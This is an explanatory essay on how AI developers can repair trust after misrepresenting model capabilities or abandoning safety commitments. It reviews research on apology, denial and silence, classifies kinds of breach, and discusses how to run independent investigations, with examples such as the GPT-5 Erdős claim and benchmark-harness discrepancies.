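# How AI developers can rebuild trust after misrepresenting capabilities or safety

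## What it means to repair trust, and when renewed trust is warranted

Trust repair means trying to regain people's confidence after a failure or deception. AI developers face this task when they overstate what a model can do or drop a safety promise, since most outsiders have to take their word on both. Management scholars and psychologists have studied trust repair for about four decades, and accounting researchers have studied companies that had to correct their published accounts.

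A small breach of trust occurred in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", hard questions left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found existing papers that already contained the solutions. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke had first written, correctly, that the problems were "listed as open", but Weil's version left out "listed". The researchers admitted the mistake, and most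 of the posts disappeared. Within a year OpenAI had a model that had helped solve long-standing open problems, as its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced, and the company needed mathematicians to believe a claim much like the one Weil had deleted.

### Trust, trustworthiness and repair

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to behave well. *How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, a research review by Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022), uses a similar definition. Trust in this sense has two parts, trusting beliefs and a trusting intention, and the first can exist without the second. Trusting beliefs are beliefs that the developer is competent, honest and well-intentioned. A trusting intention is a readiness to act on such beliefs and bear the risk of being wrong. For example, a hospital may believe everything in a developer's safety report and still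 not use the model with patients, because one mistake could do too much harm.

People may keep cooperating with a developer they don't trust. A software firm that has built its product on a model, for example, may keep paying for it because switching is expensive, even if the firm thinks the developer's figures are exaggerated. *Can You Put Humpty Together Again?*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, found that strong control systems restored cooperation better than weak ones, even though they were associated with lower trust. Steady sales may therefore reflect something other than recovered trust.

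Sharma and colleagues count any rise in trust above its level just after the breach as trust repair, and they call the repair complete when trust regains its earlier level. If customers rated a developer 6 out of 7 before an inflated score came to light, 2 a week afterwards and 3 a year later, repair has taken place but is far from complete. Researchers can measure repair defined this way, but the definition takes the old level of trust as the target, and that level may have been unwarranted. If customers gave the developer a 6 only because they did not know that it published only its best test runs, a return to 6 should not be the goal.

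Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make a party deserve trust: competence, integrity and goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, and distinguishes two senses in which trust can be warranted. Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the other party is trustworthy. A customer with excellent evidence can therefore have justified trust in a developer that is hiding something, while a careless customer's trust may be well-grounded only by luck. Someone deciding whether to believe a developer again has only the evidence to go on, so for that person trust is warranted when it rests on evidence of trustworthiness or on checks that would expose a false statement.

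### Four outcomes

After a breach, trust either returns or does not, and the developer either deserves it or does not. That makes four possible outcomes.

A company can earn back trust. *Repairing trust in organizations and institutions* (Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem, 2015) describes a British water utility that rebuilt its reputation after a scandal over manipulated data. The utility apologised unreservedly, paid customers £10.6 million in compensation and more than £2.5 million in fines, and replaced its senior managers and board. Customers were right to trust it again, provided the new managers reported data honestly.

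Trust can also return to a company without the company fixing what caused its failure. Suppose a developer inflates a benchmark score and then hires a good publicist. The chief executive gives frank interviews about lessons learned, a marketing manager leaves, and a year later surveys show that trust is back to its earlier level. Meanwhile, the same staff still pick the most flattering test runs. Bachmann and colleagues see this danger in companies generally, because outsiders struggle to tell remorse from a well-crafted show of it, and removing a few prominent people can leave the cause of the failure in place. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, this developer has completely repaired trust. Yet its customers are worse off than they were the week after the scandal, because they no longer doubt its scores.

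A company can also reform and still not be believed. It may let outsiders rerun its tests before publication and print the bad results beside the good ones, yet customers still heavily discount every figure. Bachmann and colleagues note that a damaged reputation can linger even after an inquiry clears an organisation. This distrust hurts customers, who may pass over a better or safer model. It also gives the developer less reason to keep reforms that it paid for and gained nothing from.

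Finally, trust can stay low because the developer is still untrustworthy. If a developer deletes a false claim, apologises, and publishes another false one the next quarter, customers are right not to believe it.

In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate focuses on how much people trust and neglects whether they should. O'Neill cited a 2007 poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures do not help a patient judge a particular doctor. People trust the wrong parties, like the investors O'Neill mentions who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and mistrust the wrong ones, like the parents who refused the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*,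 O'Neill said the aim should be trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused". By that standard, the customers who go on rejecting the repeat offender have done as well as those who returned to the reformed utility. A survey that measured only the level of trust would count the first group's refusal as a failure to repair trust.

### What makes a signal diagnostic

Outsiders cannot directly observe which of the four outcomes they are in. O'Neill explains that the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a false claim that everyone can detect fails at once. A dishonest developer will therefore copy whatever honest developers do, as long as copying takes little effort or money.

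A diagnostic signal is an act that a trustworthy party is much more likely to perform than an untrustworthy one. Even an admirable act that one would expect of an honest developer carries no information if a dishonest developer would have done it too. A public apology carries almost no information, since it may take only a paragraph to write. It is more diagnostic for a developer to give an external evaluator (a body outside the company that tests its models or checks its claims) the means to rerun its benchmarks and the freedom to publish the results. An honest developer loses some time and some control over the announcement, but one that inflated its figures would also have them publicly refuted.

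The same comparison between honest and dishonest companies helps with less obvious cases. When a regulator forces every company to adopt a control, adopting it reveals little about whether a company is honest. This fits research cited by Bachmann and colleagues, which found that control systems restored trust better when organisations adopted them voluntarily. A fine too small to matter to a rich company is weak evidence that its intentions have changed. The absence of an apology that admits guilt also reveals little, because lawyers routinely advise honest and dishonest companies alike against admitting fault.

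Each signal also supports only some conclusions about a company. Rerunning a benchmark helps show whether the reported score was right, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the company will keep a safety promise two years from now. The evidence needed also depends on the breach. People tend to want more evidence after a lie than after a mistake, because they think one lie reveals more about a party than one mistake does.

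### Character and checks

Signals of this kind are evidence about a developer's character. People can also rely on a developer's statements without judging its character, if someone else would catch a false statement.

OpenAI reported on its launch page that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. The organisation ARC Prize also measured 99.9% when it used OpenAI's harness, the software that presents a task to the model and manages its steps. With its own harness, ARC Prize measured 62.7%, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). Both results are real, and a customer who sees them together can tell how heavily the score depends on the harness without having to decide whether OpenAI is honest.

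Philosophers would say that this customer relies on the figures without necessarily trusting the company. Katherine Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, illustrates the difference with a tent. Campers rely on a tent to keep them dry, but if it leaks they may resent the person who promised to mend it, not the tent. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Some hold that trusting people means depending on their goodwill, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts with Hawley's. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* summarises her view that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to follow through. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. A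 developer that doesn't have outsiders test its models can disappoint people even if it never agreed to the tests, but it can betray them if it promised the tests in writing.

Hawley doubted, however, that organisations need to be trustworthy in this full sense; perhaps we need only reliability from them. When a person tells us something, they take responsibility for its truth, and some philosophers hold that this gives us a special reason to believe it. A company's statement results from internal procedures, and we can ask directly whether those procedures tend to produce true statements. Hawley compared such a statement to a reading from a complex machine. The machine cannot make promises, but we can hold the people who designed, operate and maintain it responsible for its accuracy, and resent them if they let it give misleading readings, even if we never learn their names.

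Hawley called this conclusion tentative. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, grants that the argument puts the burden of proof on those who believe in group trust, and tries to meet it with Hawley's own idea of commitments. The disagreement matters for repair because, if a developer is like a machine, an apology for a wrong benchmark score is irrelevant and the remedy is to fix the procedure that produced it. That seems about right for benchmark scores but fits safety promises less well, since machines don't make promises. Hawley also argued that we can do without talk of trustworthiness because we can require our institutions to be reliable, but limited the claim to "at least" public ones. Most AI developers are private companies, and where no law or contract obliges them to do something, outsiders may have only their promise to rely on.

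Checks can also replace trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the more we monitor and constrain people, perhaps past some threshold, the less we trust them. Bachmann and colleagues answer a similar objection to transparency by arguing that openness gives outsiders a firmer basis for judging a company, so they can then trust it in other matters that nobody inspects. Both can be true of the same customer, who stops taking the developer's word on benchmark scores but, after the scores pass inspection for several years, starts to take its word on something else.

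A check is of little use to people who cannot follow it. O'Neill pointed out that public trust had fallen over two or three decades in which accountability systems became more elaborate, and suspected that this was partly because ordinary people could not use the audits and reports. Some targets also distort the work they measure, as when schools teach to the exam. AI benchmarks can have both problems, since the public may not understand the results and developers may focus on raising scores.

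### Who does the trusting

People usually trust a company only to do particular things, and what they trust an AI developer to do depends on their relationship to it. Individual users want correct answers and a product that will not harm them, but they can test very little for themselves. Business customers want to know whether a benchmark score predicts performance on their own work. Employees' careers depend on the company, and they can see some of what it hides from everyone else. Regulators need complete disclosures and, unlike the others, can sometimes compel them. The public bears part of the risk of an accident without having bought anything, so it cannot respond by taking its business elsewhere.

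Investors want truthful accounts, but an inflated score that nobody discovers may raise the value of their shares, and an expensive safety commitment may lower it. Withdrawing that commitment could reassure investors even if it alarms the public.

A measure that wins back one group can therefore put off another. Bachmann and colleagues report that strict new internal rules helped Siemens, the German engineering company, regain outsiders' trust after its bribery scandal, but that employees found the rules reduced their flexibility with customers and suppliers. They add that tighter controls can suggest to staff that management distrusts them. However, they also cite later research in which controls were generally associated with higher employee trust, except where the controls were inconsistent, were too rigid or rewarded bad conduct.

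Most of the evidence on what works comes from laboratory experiments and from studies of restatements, which are companies' formal corrections of accounts they have already published. Experiments can show that a response causes trust to rise, because researchers describe the same breach to everyone, randomly assign participants to read an apology or a denial, and compare how far each group then trusts the offender. But the participants usually have little at stake, the effect may not last, and most of the research concerns individuals and small groups, whereas Bachmann and colleagues cite work suggesting that repair is fundamentally different for organisations. Restatement studies follow real companies and real money, sometimes for years. But companies are not randomly assigned to dismiss their chief executives, and those that do may already have differed from the rest. Share prices also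 reflect only what investors think, and mix their belief in the accounts with their hopes for profit. Restatement studies are better for judging whether trust was deserved, because researchers can check whether a company misstated its accounts again, while the offender in an experiment is often a fictional character with no later conduct to examine.

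## Deciding what kind of breach it was

Before apologising for a false claim or correcting it, a developer has to establish what was false, who knew, and when. A wrong number can come from a software bug or from a lie, and a software fix won't help if someone lied.

The false part of a claim is sometimes small. In the Erdős affair, Kevin Weil left out one word, "listed". That looks like carelessness, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that Weil knew the claim was wrong when posting it. If OpenAI had left the post up after Thomas Bloom objected, the answer to "who knew, and when" would have changed within a day.

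### Five kinds of breach

Suppose a developer announces that its new model solves 90% of the problems in a coding benchmark, and outsiders who rerun the test get 70%.

The breach may have been an honest error, meaning that nobody at the company knew the published figure was wrong and the staff had taken reasonable care. For example, the grading software, which other developers also used, may have had an undiscovered bug that marked some wrong answers as right. The test is whether a competent team following sound procedures would have published the same figure.

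In a case of carelessness, nobody knew the claim was wrong, but an ordinary check would have shown it. For example, a company's rules may require staff to search the training data for the benchmark's questions, but a team in a hurry skips the search and doesn't discover that the model has memorised many of the answers. Investigators can test for carelessness by asking which check would have caught the problem and whether competent teams normally carry it out.

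Selective reporting means publishing the favourable results and leaving out the others. A team might run a benchmark ten times, get scores between 62% and 90%, and publish only the 90%. That score is real, so checking whether the model achieved it will not uncover the problem. The test is whether a reader who also saw the missing results would reach a different conclusion. Investigators also need to find out why the team left those results out, because some teams report their best run out of habit, while others know what impression they are giving. Observers had to ask this about Meta's Llama 4, since the version that ranked highly on a public leaderboard was not the one Meta released.

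A breach is deliberate deception only if someone who approved the claim, or could have stopped it, knew it would mislead people. For example, an engineer might write to the launch manager that the model had trained on the test questions, and the manager might publish its 90% score anyway. This is deliberate because the manager knew about the problem on the day of publication. An honest error can also become deception, as when a company discovers it in March and is still quoting the old figure to customers in June.

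Finally, a company may sincerely make a promise and later drop it. Suppose a developer promises an external evaluator a month with every new model, keeps the promise for two releases, and stops when a competitor pulls ahead. The test is whether the company meant to keep the promise when it made it, and the best evidence is what it did at the time, such as hiring people for the work or moving its launch dates to allow for the month. If it did neither, the promise may have been deceptive from the start.

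A company that made a promise sincerely may still have been wrong to drop it. It may have reserved the right to revise its policy, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy, and may have good reasons for the revision. But people who relied on the promise may consider the change a breach of integrity, even if the company considers it a policy update.

One false claim can involve several kinds of breach. For example, an engineer might carelessly skip a check, a manager might pick the best run, and the chief executive might repeat the result in good faith. Classifying each person's decision is therefore more accurate than applying one label to the whole company.

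### Why the label matters

People draw different conclusions from a mistake and from a lie. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains the difference with a 1979 theory by the psychologists Reeder and Brewer. They proposed that people assume being at one end of a scale limits what someone can do, while being at the other end does not.

A grandmaster can play a bad game of chess when tired or bored, but a poor player cannot play a brilliant one. One brilliant game is therefore good evidence of skill, while one bad game is only weak evidence that a player lacks it. Integrity is judged differently, because people assume that an honest person won't cheat in any situation, whereas a dishonest person will cheat or behave well depending on what benefits them. They therefore treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty but one honest act as weak evidence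 of honesty, especially if someone was watching.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest companies knowingly publish a false figure in 1% of their announcements and dishonest companies in 50%. A single knowing falsehood then multiplies the odds that a company is dishonest by 50. A single true figure only about halves those odds, because honest companies publish true figures 99% of the time and dishonest ones 50% of the time. After one lie, the company would have to publish six true figures to bring the odds back down to where they were.

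A high benchmark score impresses people because they believe a weak model could not have achieved it. A developer that inflates a score takes advantage of this belief, which makes the breach one of integrity even though the claim is about competence.

Reeder and Brewer's theory describes how people judge individuals, and judging organisations the same way may mislead them. If one manager in a company of several thousand lied, outsiders may conclude that the whole company is dishonest. That could be unfair, or right if the manager's superiors rewarded the lie. Outsiders can't tell which until someone establishes who knew about the lie.

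The label also depends on who is describing the act. Kim and colleagues asked 200 business students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which a recruiter told the applicant that, according to staff at her former employer, she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. The staff said she didn't know the tax rules well enough in one version and that she did it on purpose in the other. The return was equally wrong in both versions, and the recruiter had no proof of either explanation.

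The students generally responded better to an apology when the accusation was of acting out of ignorance, and to a denial when it was of acting intentionally. A developer caught with a false score therefore has a motive to call it a mistake whether or not it was one. Honest and dishonest companies would both say "We made an honest mistake," so the statement doesn't help readers tell them apart. Competitors have the opposite motive, and may call a real mistake a lie.

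Calling the breach a mistake gives only partial protection. In a pilot study with 71 other students, Kim and colleagues measured trust in the applicant just before and just after she was accused. Accusing her of ignorance lowered the students' ratings of her integrity as well as her competence, and accusing her of intent lowered both ratings too. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had stopped the tape immediately after the accusation, leaving the students to wonder what else might come out. A developer that admits to a mistake but gives no details leaves its customers wondering much the same thing.

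### How accounting researchers separate errors from irregularities

Accountants have a similar problem when a company restates its accounts. US auditing standards distinguish error from fraud mainly by whether the misstatement was intentional, but researchers who study hundreds of companies cannot see intent. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008), in *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research*, proposed inferring intent from public signs.

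Sievers and Sofilkanitsch (2018), in *Financial restatements*, a survey of the research, list the criteria. A restatement counts as an irregularity, meaning an intentional misstatement, if at least one of these holds:

- the announcement describes the misstatement as an irregularity or as fraud;
- the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, or the Department of Justice is involved;
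- an independent investigation is involved.

Everything else counts as an error, including carelessness as well as honest mistakes. By this method, 26.4% of the restatements in a US government database were irregularities.

Hennes and colleagues found that fraud-related class action lawsuits followed most of the irregularities but only one of the errors. Share prices fell 14% when companies announced irregularities and 2% when they announced errors. Beneish, Marshall and Yang (2016), citing the same research in *Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms*, report that chief executives left 49% of the companies with irregularities and 8% of those with errors.

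These results support the method, but two of its three criteria depend on how people responded to the misstatement. A company that lied, escaped the regulator's notice, avoided an investigation and never used the word "fraud" would be classified as having made an error. Investors may also have been reacting partly to news of the investigation, which would make the share-price gap a less independent check than it looks. And the regulator does not notice every company equally. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that the SEC's choice of cases depends partly on how close a company is to one of its offices.

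The method would work even worse on AI developers. They rarely commission independent investigations of their benchmark scores, and no regulator routinely checks the scores, so nearly every inflated score would count as an error. An AI developer should use the accounting criteria only as grounds for suspecting intent, such as when a regulator opens an inquiry or an insider alleges fraud, and should not rule out intent just because neither has happened.

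Early labels are also unreliable because the facts come out slowly. Karpoff and colleagues traced 1,099 cases in which the SEC took action over false accounts and found an average of 9.5 public announcements per case, sometimes over several years. In such cases, the restatements listed in the government database reduced the companies' value by 7.8% on average, while the other announcements about the same misconduct reduced it by 50.4%. Anyone who judged the breach by the restatement alone would have missed most of the bad news.

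### Running the investigation

An investigation should start by preserving records. For a benchmark score, these include the exact version of the model, the test settings, the results of every run, and the drafts and messages from before the announcement. Unpublished runs can reveal selective reporting, and drafts can show who removed a caveat. The company should stop automatically deleting messages on the first day and give a copy of the records to someone outside the team that made the claim, because that team usually controls the logs.

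Companies often lose evidence while trying to do the right thing. Taking down a false post stops it from misleading more people, but the company needs to save the post and its replies first. Engineers may also overwrite the old model with a corrected one, and then nobody can rerun the original test.

Next, the company needs investigators who do not report to anyone who may have been responsible, though in practice they often do. *The Importance of Independent Internal Investigations* (Rebecca Files and Michelle Liu, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) examined 526 companies that announced major restatements between 1997 and 2017. Managers, company lawyers or others who were not independent led the investigation at 48% of these companies, more often where the chief executive was powerful. Independent directors led the rest.

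When an independent person led the investigation, chief executives were almost 50% more likely to leave and the SEC was 36% less likely to punish the company. Companies chose their own investigators, so these differences may have other causes. Independent leaders tended to get the more serious cases, which could explain some of the departures but does not easily explain the lower rate of punishment, since serious cases should be punished more often. Hiring an outside law or accounting firm made no detectable difference to punishment, which suggests that hiring a famous law firm does not replace putting an independent person in charge.

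Boards have a reason to hesitate before opening an internal investigation, because earlier studies found that companies that opened one were more likely to be punished. Files and Liu argue that those studies did not separate good investigations from bad ones. They advise boards to keep the chief executive out of the process entirely. The chemicals company Chemours went further in 2024, when it put its chief executive, finance chief and principal accounting officer on leave until an internal review had finished (Brasseur, 2024).

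Even independent investigators may blame the wrong person. Leone and Liu (2010) studied 96 newly listed companies with accounting irregularities and found that 29% of founder chief executives left, compared with 49% of non-founders. Finance chiefs were more likely to leave when the chief executive was a founder. The founders may have been harder to replace, but boards may also have let someone less powerful take the blame. In an AI company run by its founder, the obvious person to blame would be whoever ran the benchmark. Investigators should therefore trace the claim up through everyone who approved it.

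The investigating team should include someone who can rerun the tests, because a lawyer usually cannot tell whether a test was sound. The investigators' professional duties matter too. Discussing an investigation at the server maker Super Micro, a commentator told CFO Dive that lawyers owe their loyalty to the client, whereas accountants have a duty to be objective.

The company should publish the scope of the investigation before it knows the results. The scope should name the claims and models under review, the period covered, the people in charge, and whoever decides what the public will see. Otherwise, the company can choose a question whose answer it already knows. If a model scored 90% in only one of ten runs, and investigators are asked only whether it ever scored 90%, they can truthfully say yes without mentioning the other nine runs. People outside the company should be able to read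 the scope and object that it leaves out those runs.

Of the companies that Files and Liu studied, 18% hired only law firms and 1% hired only accountants, probably in part because outside lawyers make it easier to keep an investigation legally confidential. Confidentiality protects the company in court, but it can leave the public with a one-line summary. A developer that wants people to believe the findings should decide at the start to publish a factual account and keep its legal advice in a separate document.

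When the company reports, it should state what remains unknown. For example, it might write, "The published score was the best of ten runs. We do not yet know whether the manager who approved it had seen the other nine." Announcing an honest mistake on the first day, before anyone has read the messages, is tempting but risky. If the messages later show that the manager knew, the company will have made a second false claim, this time about its own honesty. A company can also misuse uncertainty by leaving the awkward question open until people forget it. To prevent this, it should say who is still working on the question and when it will next report, even if all it can report by then is that the records no longer exist.

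## Admitting the breach: apology, denial and silence

Once a developer knows what went wrong, it can admit the breach, deny it or decline to comment. Psychologists have compared these responses in experiments, and in several, denying a serious accusation restored more trust than admitting to it.

### Apology and denial

In the job interview described earlier, the accountant was accused of either ignorance or intent over the false tax return. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned the 200 students to see one of the two accusations, followed by either an apology or a denial of responsibility. When the accountant apologised, she took responsibility and said it would not happen again. When she denied responsibility, she blamed office politics at her old firm and said the new firm would have nothing to worry about.

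When a job candidate was accused of acting out of ignorance, students rated her integrity higher if she apologised (5.32 out of 7) than if she denied the accusation (4.27). When she was accused of acting intentionally, they rated it higher if she denied the accusation (4.39) than if she apologised (2.73). Their willingness to hire her followed the same pattern.

An apology confirms that the accusation is true, but it also suggests that the accused person means to change. A denial leaves open the possibility that the person is innocent. People infer more about someone from one lie than from one mistake, so when the accusation is of deliberate deception, admitting it does more harm than the implied promise to change does good. This is not the case when the accusation is of ignorance.

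In the pilot study, other students rated her integrity at 5.11 before the accusation of intent and 2.14 just after. Compared with those ratings, the apology recovered very little of the lost trust, while the denial recovered most of it.

The first experiment left open whether she was guilty. In the second, 444 students watched the interview and then read a state accountancy board ruling that found her either guilty or innocent. The table shows the average ratings from both experiments, on scales of 1 to 7.

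| Accusation | Later ruling | Integrity, after apology | Integrity, after denial | Hiring, after apology | Hiring, after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | None | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Ignorance | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Ignorance | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Intent | None | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Intent | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
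| Intent | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

An accountant who had misunderstood the tax rules and falsely denied the mistake got an integrity rating of 2.62, about the same as one who had filed a false return on purpose. A developer that denies an honest error can therefore seem as dishonest as one that misled people deliberately.

Falsely denying a deliberate act did much less damage. Once the board had found her guilty of it, students rated her integrity equally low whether she had confessed or lied, and they were about equally willing in either case to take risks with her and give her responsibility. But the lie lowered their ratings of her competence, from 5.78 to 5.11, and their willingness to hire her, from 4.07 to 2.82. Kim and colleagues called it irrational to punish a liar barely more than someone who confesses, and suggested that managers reward honesty by placing more trust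 in people who admit what they did.

These results show that a response can restore trust without deserving it. Denial worked in the first experiment because the students could not tell whether it was true, so it would have worked equally well for a guilty applicant. If a hundred companies are accused of faking their scores and all deny it, the public may give them all the benefit of the doubt. The guilty ones then regain trust that they would lose if people knew the facts. A guilty company that confesses gives people accurate information and gets a lower rating for it. The lower rating is partly fair, because the company did deceive people. But the confession is also some evidence that the company is now telling the truth, and the students gave almost no credit for that when they rated integrity.

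### Promises, apologies and later behaviour

The students in those experiments had nothing to lose by trusting the accountant. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people play a game for real money. In each of seven rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. Whether participants passed the money closely matched how much they said they trusted the partner.

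The researchers had scripted a fictional partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the remaining five. Participants who kept their money still saw what the partner would have returned. Half of all participants received a lie before each of the first two rounds, such as "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." Before the third round, participants received a promise that the partner would return $9 every time, an apology that began "I really screwed up", both messages, or neither.

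Among participants who had not been lied to, the promise raised the share who passed their money in the third round by 58 percentage points. This effect shrank to 35 points in the fourth round and 15 in the fifth, and was zero in the long run according to the researchers' model. Participants who had received no promise caught up as they watched the partner return $9 each time.

After the lies, the same promise raised passing by only about 7 points in the third round. Among participants who received no promise or apology, the lies reduced passing by 36 points in the sixth round and by an estimated 37 points in the long run, even though the partner who lied had behaved exactly as well since the third round as the one who didn't.

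Lying paid at first. In the first two rounds, a partner who lied would have earned an average of $12.10 a round, compared with $8.53 for one who took the money without lying. Over the next four rounds, however, the liar would have averaged $3.95 a round and the other partner $6.48. Relative to the other partner, the liar would have gained about $7 in the first two rounds and lost about $10 in the next four.

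The apology raised passing by only 6 points in the third round, a difference small enough to be chance, and had no detectable effect later. It included no explanation, compensation or promise, and it was for taking the money, with no mention of the lies. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a more specific apology might have worked. They also point out that the accountant's apology in the job interview included a promise that the offence would not happen again, which may partly explain why that apology worked.

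Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the game made recovery easier than it would be for a company. Good behaviour can restore trust only if people can see it, and in the game everyone saw the partner's later behaviour, including people who had stopped passing money. A customer who has left an AI developer may not notice its next ten accurate benchmark scores. Players could also easily count $9, whereas most customers cannot tell an honest score from an inflated one.

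### Declining to comment

Lawyers often advise accused companies to say nothing. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested a response that neither confirms nor denies the accusation. They showed 102 American graduate students versions of a job interview with an accountant. In some versions, she said the details should stay between her and her old firm.

When a job candidate was accused of acting out of ignorance, students rated her integrity at 4.17 if she declined to comment, about the same as if she denied the accusation (4.21) and well below the rating if she apologised (4.98). When she was accused of acting intentionally, her rating for declining to comment was 3.57, between those for an apology (2.22) and a denial (4.41), but students were hardly more willing to hire her after she declined to comment than after she apologised.

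In a second experiment, 241 students in Singapore watched news reports about a chief executive who asked employees to take a 10% pay cut. He promised to give up about a tenth of his own pay, which helped persuade them to agree. The students then read that he had received the money after all, because his contract did not allow the company to take it back. The two versions of the story differed in whether he had known this when he made the promise.

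If he had not known, students rated his integrity at 4.70 after an apology, 3.99 after a denial and 3.60 if he declined to comment for legal reasons. If he had known, the ratings were 2.27, 2.81 and 2.49. Denial again earned the highest rating, but all three were poor. This experiment is probably the closest of these to a broken safety promise, and it suggests that a developer that made a promise it knew it could not keep will gain little from any of these responses.

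Ferrin and colleagues explain the poor results of silence with the philosopher Baruch Spinoza's idea that we believe a statement as soon as we understand it, and reject it only later if we have a reason to. On this view, people who hear an accusation start by believing it, and silence gives them no reason to stop. Students in Singapore tended to see the chief executive's refusal to comment as fairly legitimate, but it still helped him little. Ferrin and colleagues warn that silence may help win a legal case while damaging the company's reputation and its relationship with the people it let down.

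### When the accused is a company

In most of these experiments, the accused was an individual, but a company may not get the same benefit of the doubt. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) analysed responses from 282 students at Lund University in Sweden. The students read newspaper articles about Renergi, a fictional Swedish energy company suspected of bribing foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, the investigation was unfinished and the officials denied taking money. In the strong-evidence version, a hidden camera had filmed an official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. The company then either confessed and apologised or dismissed the allegations as "groundless".

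When the evidence was weak, students rated the company's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. The researchers had expected the film to reverse this result, but with the film, the rating was still higher after a denial (3.16) than after an apology (2.43). The film did remove denial's clear advantage in the students' willingness to rely on the company.

Fuoli and colleagues offer several explanations. Students who saw the strong evidence rated its strength at only 4.84 out of 7, so many still had some doubt. Most were Swedish, and Swedes tend to trust their courts, so they may have assumed that a guilty company would not dare to lie. The denial was also firm and gave no reasons, so students had no argument to challenge. Even the highest integrity rating was below the middle of the scale, so the denial reduced students' distrust of Renergi but did not make them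 think it honest.

### Why the results conflict

Other research on how companies respond to crises has mostly favoured apology. Fuoli and colleagues point out that many of those studies described accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, which people tend to see as failures of competence. An apology also did better in the job interview when the failure was one of competence. Some of the studies measured a company's image rather than people's willingness to rely on it. Others combined the apology with something else, such as a drug company's promise to pay patients' medical bills.

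Some denials also give a different account of what happened. *Denials and apologies* describes two experiments with a total of 465 participants. In one, Peter, a business partner, withdrew 40% of his staff from a joint project. One group read that he denied it was his fault and said a former employee had hired his best workers. The other read that he apologised and admitted moving staff to a more attractive project. People were more willing to reconcile with him after the denial (4.03 versus 3.18 on a seven-point scale). But the two groups had read about different events. Losing workers to a competitor is more forgivable than abandoning a partner for a better deal, and participants had little reason to doubt Peter's story.

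Peter's denial was close to an excuse, which admits the harm but blames something else. A justification accepts responsibility but argues that the act was right. *To justify or excuse?*, which combined 54 samples from earlier research, found that excuses generally worked better than justifications. A company may therefore be tempted to blame its suppliers, its software or the pressure of competition. But someone may disprove a false excuse, just as they may disprove a false denial.

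The effect of a response also depends on whether people believe it. In *Denials and apologies*, denial's advantage in deflecting blame was much larger among participants who thought Peter was sincere. In an experiment with 368 people, Brühl, Basel and Kury (2018), in *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, found that an apology restored more trust than an excuse or a refusal to accept blame because people found it more credible, but also reduced trust more because it made the company seem more responsible. Apology could therefore work better than denial when people are sure that the company is guilty, since they already hold it responsible and will not believe a denial.

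Most of these experiments share a serious limitation. Researchers typically measured trust within minutes of the response, and the participants were strangers to the accused, whereas an AI developer's customers may have used its products for years. Kim and colleagues expected their results to hold in longer relationships, but they cite an earlier experiment in which admission worked better after a short interaction and denial after a long one. The participants also usually could not investigate the accusation, while journalists, competitors and researchers may spend months examining a disputed benchmark score.

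### What a guilty developer should say

Suppose a developer has deliberately inflated a score and cares only about whether customers will return, which resembles the hiring question in the job interview ratings. By those ratings, denying the accusation scores 0.88 points higher than confessing if nobody proves it (4.45 against 3.57), but 1.25 points lower if somebody does (2.82 against 4.07). As a rough calculation, denial is then the better choice only if the chance of proof is below about 41%.

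That threshold combines ratings from two groups of students judging a fictional accountant, so it is only a rough estimate. It also depends on the measure. If only integrity ratings mattered, denial would score slightly higher than apology even if proof were certain. For a real mistake, apologising led to higher integrity and hiring ratings than denial, whether or not proof emerged.

Proof of an inflated score will often emerge. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the test, and some of the engineers who know the original result will eventually work elsewhere. Meta, for example, denied wrongdoing over its Llama 4 scores, and an admission came later. A broken safety promise can be even harder to hide, because outsiders may notice that a promised report never appeared. A developer that denies either kind of breach should expect the denial to fail and to make its next promise less believable.

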